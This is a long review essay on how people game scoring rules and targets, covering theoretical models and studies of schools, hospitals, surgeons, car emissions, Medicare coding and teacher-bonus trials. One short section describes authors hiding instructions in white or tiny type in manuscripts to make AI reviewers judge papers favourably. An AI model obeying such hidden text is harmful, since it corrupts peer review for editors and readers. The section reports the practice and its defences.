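Suppose a real point takes 0.2 units of effort and a cosmetic one 0.1. If 80% of a real point survives until next year, a person who gains one now needs 0.8 fewer new points then. If she values effort saved next year at 90% of effort saved now, the real point takes a net effort of 0.2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.056, which is less than the cosmetic point takes. If only 40% survives, the net effort is 0.128, and no sequence of pass marks will lead her to improve. In general, this is true in their model if (1 − βγ)*c*⁺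 is greater than *c*⁻, where β is how much she values next year relative to this one, γ is the share of skill that survives, and *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ are the effort needed for a real and a cosmetic point.

Even when people can improve, the pass marks have to be set so that they choose to. In one model, people move up a level when they pass and down when they fail, and each promotion adds some skill through better teaching or resources. If the pass mark is too low, people game the test and rely on those resources to raise their skill. If it is too high, they game the test or give up, because maintaining that much skill would take more effort than it is worth. Under fairly mild conditions, though, a suitable series of pass marks can bring a person to any level through honest effort alone.

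A related paper by the same researchers, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), compares people who never game with people who never improve. If each stage is only slightly harder than the last, those who never game can do better in the long run. Under other sequences, those who never improve do better, and completely unqualified people can reach very high levels. Both papers are theoretical and assume that the scorer knows the costs and how fast skills fade, so they show that such a system is possible, but not that any existing one works this way.

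### Retraining on behaviour the model has caused

A scorer that doesn't know how people will respond can retrain its model as new data come in. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyse the effects of repeated retraining in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the data. This includes all the gaming described so far, as well as cases where the prediction changes the outcome being predicted. If a bank thinks a customer is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, the rate makes her more likely to default.

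"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two kinds of rule. A *stable* rule is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining on that data doesn't change it. An *optimal* rule has the lowest error of all rules when each is judged on the data it would produce. In Frankel and Kartik's model, for instance, the lender settled at a stable weight of 0.68, but the optimal weight was 0.59.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a lender. Suppose half the lender's applicants are weak and half are strong, and that 70% of the weak and 30% of the strong would default if the lender had no influence on them. The lender sets loan terms based on its predictions. For each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%, those terms raise or lower the real default rate by a fifth of a point.

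| Rule | Predicted default rate, weak applicants | Actual rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to old data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Retraining takes the prediction for weak applicants from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and eventually to 75%, where it is exactly right. The optimal rule gives a prediction that is wrong by nearly 7 points, but it has a lower error because it makes people's outcomes easier to predict. Under this rule, more weak applicants default and fewer strong applicants do. "Optimal" here means only that the rule minimises prediction error, and a lender that cared about its borrowers might well prefer another rule.

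Retraining does not always converge on a stable rule. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the condition for convergence as ε < γ/β. Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far they can shift when the rule changes by one unit. γ is the strong convexity of the error, a minimum for how sharply the error curves upwards as the rule moves away from its best value. β is the smoothness of the error, which limits how fast its slope can change when the rule or the data change. (These are not the β and γ of the model with promotions.) Roughly, retraining converges if people's response is weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best rule. The distance to the stable rule then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each retraining. In the loan example, it falls from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

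If the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but it isn't guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues also show that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal rules lie close together, so a scorer that retrains until its rule stops changing will end up with one close to the best possible.

The guarantee doesn't cover simple pass-or-fail decisions, because the number of wrong decisions changes in jumps as the mark moves. In the example with 100 applicants, a mark of 60 leaves 10 unqualified people with scores of exactly 60. An analyst who looks at the new data will raise the mark slightly to exclude them. Applicants then buy slightly more points, and the mark creeps up until it reaches 65. By then, half of the people who bought points to reach the mark are qualified, so excluding them wouldn't reduce the number of wrong decisions. Retraining stops there with five wrong decisions, although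 a mark of 70 would produce none.

Every mark from 65 to 70 is stable in this example. Milli and colleagues also find a range of stable marks in their model, and the most accurate mark is at the top of that range. They consider the range an advantage because a scorer can choose a stable mark that burdens qualified people less.

### People who don't aim perfectly

These calculations assume that people know the rule exactly and respond in the best possible way. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that this assumption is a poor basis for setting pass marks. If it were true, scores would pile up exactly at the mark, with nobody just below it.

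Several existing datasets have been checked for a jump in scores at the cut-off. A common cut-off for American prime-rate loans was a credit score of 620, but scores from 2003 show no visible jump there. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to buy just enough fake reviews to reach the next half star, but the ratings show no significant jump at those points. Scores in New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, because teachers grading the papers raised pupils' scores just enough to pass. The jumps disappeared after reforms in 2012 took away that opportunity. In a Kenyan field trial, people who could see the scoring formula tended to respond in the right direction, but their responses varied a lot.

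This is good evidence that borrowers don't hit a cut-off exactly, but much weaker evidence that they don't game their scores. Lenders use different cut-offs and consider more than the credit score, which would blur any jump, and borrowers may improve their scores without knowing the cut-offs.

Small departures from the assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose that a random 10% of the applicants in the example never buy points. Those with true scores between 60 and the pass mark appear in the data as qualified people whom the scorer rejected. Their number grows as retraining raises the mark. When the mark reaches just under 65, the analyst does better to drop it back to 60, and the climb starts again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in a setting like this, even a tiny share of people who never buy points means that no mark is stable and retraining moves it back and forth.

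In the noisy-response model, each person aims at a slightly mistaken version of the rule. Some people gain more points than they need, while others fall short. Scores no longer pile up at the mark, and stable marks exist again, even if some people never respond.

The most accurate mark is also typically lower when not everyone optimises perfectly. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare a wide range of models in which nobody spends more than passing is worth and nobody does worse when the mark falls. Under some mild conditions, assuming that everyone optimises perfectly gives the highest mark, and so the greatest social burden. A scorer that relies on this assumption may be guarding against gaming that mostly isn't happening. In the example with 100 applicants, the best mark is still 70 if 10% never buy points, although one qualified person who doesn't buy points then fails. If more than half never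 buy points, the best mark is 60 again.

### Instructions to an AI reviewer

When a language model assigns the score, people can game it in a new way, by putting instructions in their text that the model may follow. Some reviewers of scientific papers have begun to use language models, with or without permission. In 2025 it emerged that some authors had added hidden instructions to their manuscripts, telling any AI reviewer to judge the paper favourably. They used white or very small type, which a human would miss but a program extracting the text would pick up.

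Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. It is unclear how many reviews the hidden text changed, if any. Raising the pass mark works against the cosmetic points in the example because weaker applicants must do more to reach it. A stricter standard would not separate good papers from bad ones here, because adding a hidden sentence takes almost no effort for either. Conferences can do more by removing invisible text before giving the paper to a model, though that would not stop authors from writing visible text to raise the model's score.

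## How much gaming do the records of schools, hospitals and firms show?

The models of credit scores and pass marks predict gaming from assumptions about what people give up and gain by it. The actual amount of gaming is hard to establish because people who game a measure rarely record it. Researchers mostly rely on four methods, each of which can lead them to mistake something innocent for gaming.

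| Method | Sign of gaming | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison measure that carries no reward | Scores rise on the rewarded measure but not on the other | The two cover different skills, or people try less hard when nothing depends on the result |
| Bunching past a threshold | Too many cases only just pass and too few only just fail | Staff worked harder on the cases that were about to fail |
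| Statistical traces of falsification | Patterns that honest work rarely leaves | Chance, or unusual teaching |
| Independent re-measurement | The score falls when an outsider measures again | Conditions differed, or the second measurement has errors of its own |

Bunching, where results cluster just inside a target, is the easiest sign of gaming to see and to misread. Suppose an ambulance service has to reach patients within eight minutes. In an ordinary month it would reach 60 of them between the seventh and eighth minute and 50 between the eighth and ninth. If the log shows 95 and 15, about 35 calls have moved from just over the limit to just under it. The crews may have driven faster on those calls, or a clerk may have changed the times afterwards, and the log would look the same either way.

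Evidence of gaming also doesn't establish whether the gaming caused inflation, severance or harm to the target. Most of the studies below were designed to detect only one of these effects.

### Test scores in Chicago

In 1996 the Chicago public schools attached high stakes to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam they had used for years. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and its staff could then lose their jobs. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum standard in reading and maths to move up a year.

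Scores rose sharply. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002), a working paper that became a journal article in 2005, the economist Brian Jacob compared them with scores in other large Midwestern cities. He puts the effect at about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading, which is large for a school reform.

Chicago's pupils also sat a state exam that the new policy did not use. Their state scores had been catching up with those of other poor urban districts since the early 1990s, and in most grades they kept doing so at the same pace after the policy began. Once Jacob allowed for that trend and for pupils' backgrounds, the estimated effect of the policy on state scores was slightly negative.

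He then looked at which questions pupils had improved on, using years in which they sat an identical form of the Iowa test. In maths, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on computation and number concepts, but by only 1.7 points on estimation, data interpretation and word problems. The Iowa test puts more weight on computation than the state exam does. In reading, the gains were similar across question types but larger at the end of the test than at the start, at 6.7 points on the last fifth of the questions and 3.6 points on the first fifth. This suggests that pupils had become less likely to give up before the end.

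If the target is general skill in maths and reading, this is inflation. But pupils did get better at computing with fractions, so part of what looks like inflation is the shift of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Jacob found the same shift between subjects. Scores in science and social studies, which didn't count, also rose, but maths and reading scores rose two to four times as much. Schools also changed which pupils were measured. The share of pupils in special education rose from 11.6% to 13.9%, and many of their scores were left out of the official figures.

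Jacob's study gives only weak evidence that Iowa test scores stopped reflecting what pupils had learned. The weakest schools gained most on the Iowa test and also held up better than the strongest schools on the state exam, so results on the two tests were still partly linked. The study also does not establish harm. State scores kept rising in absolute terms, and Jacob thinks this may mean that pupils gave up little in other skills.

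The state exam is also a flawed comparison measure. It carried stakes too, since the state published the results and from 1995 used them to put weak schools on a watch list. Schools may have focused on it until the city's policy made the Iowa test more pressing. Pupils who knew they could be held back only for their Iowa scores may also have stopped trying on the state exam. Either change would make the gains on the Iowa test look less real than they were.

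Score inflation also occurred beyond Chicago. In a later paper, *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob compared state tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a low-stakes national test, and found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

### Altered answer sheets

Some Chicago teachers went beyond drilling their pupils and tampered with the tests. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms where a teacher or administrator had done this. They used every answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave between 1993 and 2000, covering more than 40,000 classroom-years.

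Jacob and Levitt's method combines two signs, neither convincing alone. One is a large gain in scores that vanishes the next year, when the pupils have a different teacher. For each class, they square its percentile rank for this year's gain, then add the square of one minus its rank for the following year's gain. A class at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th next year gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If a good teacher takes her class to the 95th percentile and it drops only to the 60th because the pupils retain much of what she taught, it gets 0.90 + 0.16 = 1.06.

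The other sign is an unusual pattern in the answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same answers to a block of questions for half the class, so the method looks for the run of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. It also checks how closely pupils' answers agree overall, whether they agree far more on some questions than on others, and whether pupils got hard questions right but missed easy ones.

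As answer patterns go from ordinary to fairly suspicious, the share of classes with a large temporary gain in scores rises only slightly, but it rises sharply among the most suspicious classes. Jacob and Levitt estimate what that share would be in the most suspicious group if the slight trend continued, and count the excess as cheating. They find cheating in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one test, depending on where they set the cut-offs, and in roughly 4% to 5% of classes on at least one of the four tests in a year.

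In spring 2002 the school district let researchers check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the exam, with outsiders running the retest. The researchers had sorted the classrooms into groups beforehand. The figures are average gains since spring 2001, on the test's own scale.

| Type of classroom | Reading, original test | Reading, retest | Maths, original test | Maths, retest |
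|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Weak teacher, suspected of cheating | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Random choice (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The retest results are among the strongest evidence of gaming. If pupils had just tried less hard on the retest, scores should have fallen by similar amounts in all four groups, but they barely changed in the honest ones.

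The second row is the most interesting for severance. The average gain across the district was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in maths, so these classrooms looked slightly better than average on the original test. The retest showed that their pupils had made only about half the normal progress. An official who used the original scores to find struggling teachers would have missed some of them.

Cheating added very little to the overall rise in Chicago's scores because so few classrooms did it. It became more common when the stakes rose. In a class one standard deviation below average, the chance of cheating on a given test rose by 0.43 percentage points when the probation policy began, and by about 0.65 points when automatic promotion ended. Those are big increases from a base rate of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant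 change. Cheating was also more common where it was easier. Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat, while cheating was 65% rarer in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have had to work with two sets of correct answers.

The 4% to 5% estimate is probably too low, because Jacob and Levitt's method misses many cheats. They tested it by altering some answer sheets themselves. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, the method detected the change 4% of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it still missed more than 40% of cases. But it wrongly flagged only 2% of good teachers who had produced the same gains honestly. The estimate also leaves out teachers who filled in blank answers at random, which seems to have been common.

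The estimate assumes that without cheating, the weak link between the two signs would have stayed weak among the most suspicious classes, but nobody can check this directly. The retest can't confirm the overall rate either, because most of the retested classes were not chosen at random. The method also can't distinguish a teacher who changed answers from one who had seen the questions in advance.

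### Targets in English hospitals

From 2001 the Department of Health in England published star ratings for trusts, the public bodies that ran hospitals and ambulances. Waiting times counted heavily in the ratings. Under this regime, which academics called "targets and terror", managers of poorly rated trusts risked being sacked.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) documents large improvements in reported performance. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some trusts managed only 40%, but a year after the target became central to the ratings, the worst trust was at nearly 70%. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004.

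Some ambulance response times were false. An official inspectorate found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" theirs to bring them under eight minutes. Corrected records show a spike in calls at eight minutes and almost none just after, whereas in accurate records the number of calls tails off unevenly as response times get longer. Trusts also had some choice over which calls to count, since the share they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

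Emergency departments showed bunching too, but with a much milder peak, at four hours. Here the innocent explanation is plausible, because a nurse who sees that a patient has waited three and a half hours can go and find a doctor. But some hospitals gamed the target by keeping patients outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others drafted in extra staff or cancelled operations while the department was measuring performance. A rule that patients must reach a bed within 12 hours led hospitals to put trolleys in hallways and call them beds.

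Comparing official figures with patient surveys gives some idea of the scale of gaming. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Not all of this gap is gaming, because patients misjudge how long they waited, not everyone answers surveys, and many hospitals were recording times on old computer systems. The survey figure had also risen from 69% two years before, which suggests that some of the progress was real.

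In 2002, auditors spot-checked figures on planned operations at 41 trusts. They found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 trusts and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. An earlier inquiry had found that nine trusts improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed at between 7% and 33% across the studies they reviewed.

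One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards it. The hospital's incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that is likely to be an underestimate.

Inspectors and journalists found gaming where they happened to look, but nobody audited a random sample of trusts. Bevan and Hood therefore decline to say how much of the improvement was genuine.

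### Did English waits really fall?

Scotland had much the same health service as England but did not adopt the targets, so economists compared the two to see whether patients in England did better. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared changes in the share of people on each country's waiting lists who had waited more than six, nine or twelve months. Long waits fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the effect differed between the two. According to the Office of Health Economics in London (OHE, 2016), the share waiting more than six months fell by about 6 to 7 percentage points.

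A University of Bristol summary of the research reports that hospitals did not achieve this by making people with short waits wait longer, and that shorter waits fell too. In *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010), the same economists then looked for damage elsewhere. According to OHE's summary of the follow-up work, the quality of care did not suffer, judging by deaths and readmissions.

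In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman examined whether hospitals gamed the four-hour emergency target or neglected other work to meet it (effort substitution). They found large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the side effects they tested for.

These results conflict less with Bevan and Hood's than they seem to. A third of ambulance trusts can falsify some of their times while ambulances in general get faster. A hospital can delay eye appointments until some patients go blind without changing the average death or readmission rate of English hospitals, both of which are crude measures of quality. Kelman and Friedman could test only for side effects that showed up in hospital records, so they can't rule out neglect of work that nobody counted.

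The comparison with Scotland controls for anything that affected both countries, but it has a different weakness. If English managers misreported their waiting lists and Scottish managers had no reason to, the misreporting would look like improvement. It would have to be widespread to explain the whole effect, and the spot checks found deliberate misreporting at only three of 41 trusts. Most likely, the targets worked, the official figures overstated how well, and a small number of patients were worse off as a result. Neither group of studies tested for severance.

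### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass patients in December 1990, and later added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more about his condition than the state's records contain.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients who all look the same in the records. She can tell that 80 of them have a 1% chance of dying and 20 have a 10% chance, so she expects 2.8 deaths. If she turns away 15 of the riskier patients and operates on 15 more of the safer kind, she expects about 1.5. Her published death rate nearly halves, although she is no better at surgery. If the 15 people she turned away each have a 20% chance of dying without the operation, on average 1.5 more of them will die than if she had operated,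 and none of their deaths will appear on her record.

Early studies of New York found that the death rate among patients who had bypass surgery fell, and concluded that report cards had improved care. The same method would have wrongly credited the surgeon in the example with better care. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem in *Is More Information Better?* by also following elderly patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on don't affect who is in that group. The data cover nearly 1.8 million heart attack patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994, and about a million patients who had bypass surgery.

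The researchers judged how ill patients were beforehand by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, that cost fell by 7% for bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania but barely changed for those in other states. For heart-attack patients, it rose by similar amounts everywhere. Surgeons in the two states had shifted towards healthier patients, and the shift was about 4% to 5% after allowing for other differences.

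A heart-attack patient's chance of a bypass within a year also rose, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of 13.1%, and all of the increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before. These healthier patients got slightly better results. Sicker patients got fewer of the alternative procedures that open blocked arteries, and they did worse. Their readmission rate for heart failure rose by more than 2 percentage points, against an average of 9.4%, and their rate of second heart attacks rose by about half a point. Their death rate rose in one version of the analysis and showed no clear change in another.

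When Dranove and colleagues repeated the earlier studies' approach and looked only at bypass patients, they too found that the share who died within a year fell by about a percentage point. The published measure improved while a group of patients who were mostly not counted in it got worse care. Of the studies in this section, this one has the best evidence that a measure harmed its target.

Report cards also did some good. Teaching hospitals took on more of the sickest heart-attack patients, so report cards may have helped those who most needed a good hospital to find one. The harm outweighed this benefit over the study period of at most four years, but Dranove and colleagues note that weak surgeons might retire or improve in the longer run.

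Because only two states published report cards, any other change in their cardiac care at the same time could be mistaken for an effect of publication. The main results hold when the researchers compare the two states only with three of their neighbours, and when they allow for trends already under way, but the rise in costs does not clearly hold in either case. The study also can't show what surgeons were thinking. In a separate survey, 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass.

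### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

For many years European regulators measured a car's fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions on rollers in a laboratory. Taxes in several countries depended on the result, and from 2009 an EU law limited the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, with fines for exceeding the limit. The fuel drivers buy each time they fill up provides an independent check on the laboratory figure.

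The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with drivers' fuel records in several countries. It found that new cars emitted about 8% more than their official figure in 2001 and 39% more in 2017. If a driver replaced a 2001 car rated at 7 litres per 100 km with a 2017 car rated at 5 litres, the official figures would show a 29% fuel saving. With those average gaps, actual use would fall from about 7.6 litres to about 7, a saving of 8%.

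Much of this was legal because the old rules left a lot of room for interpretation. Manufacturers could test a car with its battery fully charged, on favourable tyres, and without optional equipment that most buyers would choose. This is a very pure form of cosmetic conformity, because the laboratory reading is accurate for the car as tested.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised an official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. The case concerned nitrogen oxides from diesel engines, which damage the lungs, rather than fuel consumption. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide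 had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. This case should not be counted as part of the 39%, since a car can have a large fuel gap without illegal software.

A gap between a car's fuel use in the laboratory and on the road is, on its own, weak evidence of gaming, because no laboratory test reproduces hills, traffic and air conditioning. Growth in the gap under an unchanged test is much better evidence. Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used fuel records from Dutch drivers and found that the gap grew sharply after governments tightened their policies. Changes in how people drive could explain that only if they happened at the same time.

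They also asked who gained from the gaming. Misleading ratings lead some buyers to choose the wrong car, but gaming a test is cheaper than building a more efficient engine, and competition passes part of that saving on to buyers through lower prices. In their model of the car market, the lower prices outweigh the mistakes, so buyers gain overall. The gaming harms everyone affected by the extra emissions that the policy was supposed to prevent. This result depends on their estimates of what buyers would pay and what real improvements would have cost, neither of which appears in fuel records.

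The growing gap is clear inflation. It involves severance only to the extent that the gap differs between models.

The EU began to replace the test in 2017 with a stricter one, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure. Newer cars also carry meters that record their actual fuel use, and in 2024 the European Commission published the first large set of readings, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars used about 24% more fuel than their rating and diesel cars about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted around three and a half times their official figure, largely because owners charged them much less often than the test assumed. The fault lies in the test's assumption, though a manufacturer still benefits when it sells hybrids to people who never plug them in. The International Council on Clean Transportation used German drivers' own reports to estimate that the gap under the new test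 grew from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. The two sets of figures come from different drivers and methods, so the fall from 39% is real but hard to measure exactly.

### Diagnoses that raise an insurer's payments

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, lets them choose a private plan, called a Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays the insurer a sum for each member, and pays more for members who are likely to need expensive care. It predicts this with a risk score based largely on the diagnoses in their medical records, so a plan earns more if doctors record more conditions. In traditional Medicare, the government mostly pays doctors for the services they provide, and an extra diagnosis earns them little.

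*Upcoding*, by Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton (2020), compared average risk scores across whole counties as private plans grew. Comparing people in private plans directly with those in traditional Medicare could mislead, because sicker people might prefer one kind of insurance. Suppose a county's average risk score is 1.00, and a tenth of its residents move from traditional Medicare to private plans. The average stays at 1.00 if the move changes only who insures them, but rises to 1.01 if private plans record 10% more illness in the same people. Average scores did rise as private plans grew, by enough to imply that the same person scores 6% to 16% higher in a private plan. The difference was larger where insurer and doctors were more closely integrated, so that the person filling in the record had more reason to care about the payment.

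This is inflation, and taxpayers bear the cost. There is probably some severance too, because plans that record more intensively make their members look sicker, relative to those of other plans, than they are. The design assumes that people in counties where private plans grew quickly were not also becoming ill faster. It can't show whether private plans record too much or traditional Medicare too little, and isn't meant to, because the government overpays relative to traditional Medicare in either case.

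In March 2025 the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that the government would spend $84 billion, or 20%, more on private-plan members that year than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. It attributed about $40 billion of this to private plans recording diagnoses more intensively. Most of the rest arose because private plans attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict, which is a flaw in the scores that can occur without gaming.

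Insurers reject this account. Their trade association, AHIP, has called the Commission's method flawed, and the industry argues that private plans look harder for illness, find conditions that traditional Medicare misses, and treat them earlier. Some of the extra diagnoses are surely correct, but if plans were finding illness in order to treat it, treatment should usually follow. In 2024 the health department's inspector general estimated that insurers had received $7.5 billion for 2023 for diagnoses that appeared only in health assessments and related chart reviews, with no other record of care for the condition that year. Those patients either went untreated for a condition their insurer knew about or did not have it.

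## What do randomised experiments show?

Jacob could compare Chicago's schools only with those in other cities, and Dranove and colleagues could compare New York and Pennsylvania only with other states. Something else may have changed in those places at the same time. A randomised experiment largely removes this problem. If a lottery decides which schools get a bonus scheme, the schools with and without it will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. Any later difference too large to be chance must then come from the scheme.

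Researchers can distinguish improvement from inflation if both groups also take an unrewarded comparison test. Severance is harder to detect because it depends on how well scores predict the target within each group, which researchers can't determine by comparing averages.

### Teacher bonuses in Kenya and Andhra Pradesh

Two trials of teacher bonuses had nearly opposite results. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, in *Teacher Incentives* (2010), studied a programme that ran in rural western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. A lottery assigned 50 primary schools to the programme and 50 to a control group. Teachers at the schools with the best or most improved results in government exams won prizes worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary.

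In the second year, pupils in the programme schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the exams that counted. They did no better on unrelated exams. Teachers missed as many days as before and set no more homework, but they held more test preparation sessions. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2003), in an earlier version of *Teacher incentives*, add that teaching methods did not change and that pupils lost their gains after the programme ended. Gains from good teaching often fade too, so the loss alone would be weak evidence that the gains came from drill.

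The prize formula also affected who sat the exam. It gave absent pupils a low score to stop schools from keeping weak pupils away. Suppose 30 of a school's 40 pupils sit the exam and average 50 marks, and the formula gives the other ten 15 each. The school's average is 41.25. If teachers persuade five of the absent pupils to come and they score 30 each, the average rises to about 43, although nobody has learned anything more. In the trial, more pupils sat the exam, while the dropout rate stayed the same.

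*Teacher Performance Pay* (Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, 2011) reports on a trial in 300 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher earned a bonus for her own pupils' gains in maths and language. In another 100, the teachers shared a bonus based on the whole school's gains, and the remaining 100 had no bonus. The tests mixed "mechanical" questions like those in the textbook with "conceptual" ones that asked for the same knowledge in an unfamiliar form. Pupils in the bonus schools did better than those in the schools without bonuses on both kinds of question, and also in science and social studies, which did not count towards the bonus.

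| | Kenya | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 50 with prizes, 50 without | 200 with bonuses, 100 without |
| Reward | Prizes for the best and most improved schools | Money for each percentage point of gain |
| Gain on rewarded tests in the second year, in standard deviations | About 0.14 | 0.27 in maths, 0.17 in language |
| Gain elsewhere | None found on unrelated exams | 0.11 in science, 0.18 in social studies |
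| Teacher attendance | No change | No change |
| Change in teachers' work | More test preparation sessions | Extra classes, homework and practice tests, by teachers' own account |

The size of the reward probably doesn't explain the difference. The Indian bonus averaged about 3% of a year's pay, or 36% of a month's, which is within the range of the Kenyan prizes. Teacher absence doesn't explain it either, since it was high in both places and didn't fall in either.

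Differences between the tests are a more promising explanation. Kenyan teachers were preparing pupils for an established government exam whose format they knew well. In Andhra Pradesh, drilling pupils on textbook questions would have done little to raise their scores on the conceptual ones. The payment rules may have mattered too. Kenyan teachers competed against other schools for prizes and depended on their colleagues' results, while Indian teachers with individual bonuses earned more for each extra point their pupils gained. But the shared bonus in India also worked, at least in the trial's small schools, where only a few teachers split it.

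The pupils' ages also differed, since the Kenyan prizes covered the upper primary grades and the Indian bonuses covered the first five years of school. A young child who learns to read better will probably do better in a science test too. Teaching one subject may therefore have made another easier to teach and, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, that justifies a stronger incentive.

Two trials can't settle which of these differences mattered most. The Kenyan trial also doesn't rule out a small gain on the unrelated exams, which a trial of 100 schools could easily miss. Low motivation on an exam that doesn't count is less of a concern in Kenya than in Chicago, because the control pupils had no more reason to try. Both trials compared average scores, so they provide evidence about inflation and improvement but not about severance.

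### Finding out what each behaviour costs to change

An experiment with smartphone users in Nairobi did measure severance. Many Kenyan lenders set credit limits partly by how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned to adjust that use. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested whether a lender could measure in advance how people would respond to its rule and design the rule to account for those responses. Financial regulations kept them from making real loans, so they paid each participant according to predictions about that person.

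The participants, 1,557 adults, installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. In some weeks they received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app offered each person a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. A few offers instead took money away for each call or text.

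The researchers used the random payments to measure how hard each behaviour is to change. Suppose changing a behaviour by Δ actions costs a person *c*Δ²/2, and she earns *b* for each action. Her best choice is Δ = *b*/*c*, as with Frankel and Kartik's borrowers. The researchers chose *b* and observed Δ, so they could work out *c*. If a payment of one US cent per text (about one shilling at the time) leads people to send 29 extra texts a week, *c* for texts is 1/29, or about 0.034.

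That is roughly what they found. On their estimates, one cent a time buys:

| Behaviour | Extra actions per week |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 |
| Texts received | 27 |
| Calls made | 2 |
| Calls received | 0.9 |

The average length of a person's calls barely changed. The individual estimates are rough. For example, a simpler calculation for texts sent gives 24.5, with a standard error of 16. But together the results leave little doubt that people changed the behaviours they were paid for.

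People also differed in their ability to game the measure. Those who described themselves as good with technology found it 9% easier to change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### A rule built on those costs

The next step was to predict a fixed characteristic, such as income, from phone use. The standard method finds the weights that work best on people's natural behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues' method finds the weights that should work best after people have responded to them. If a person's natural level of behaviour *k* is *n*ₖ and her gaming ability is γ, a rule with weight *b*ₖ on that behaviour leads her to

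*x*ₖ = *n*ₖ + γ*b*ₖ/*c*ₖ.

A computer then searches for the constant α and the weights that minimise the average of

(*y* − α − Σ*b*ₖ*x*ₖ)²,

where *y* is what the scorer would pay her if it knew the truth. Since the scorer doesn't know each person's γ, the computer averages over the range of gaming ability in the earlier weeks. This is Frankel and Kartik's lender with commitment, extended to many behaviours and using measured costs.

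The two methods produced these rules for income, in cents per action:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 |

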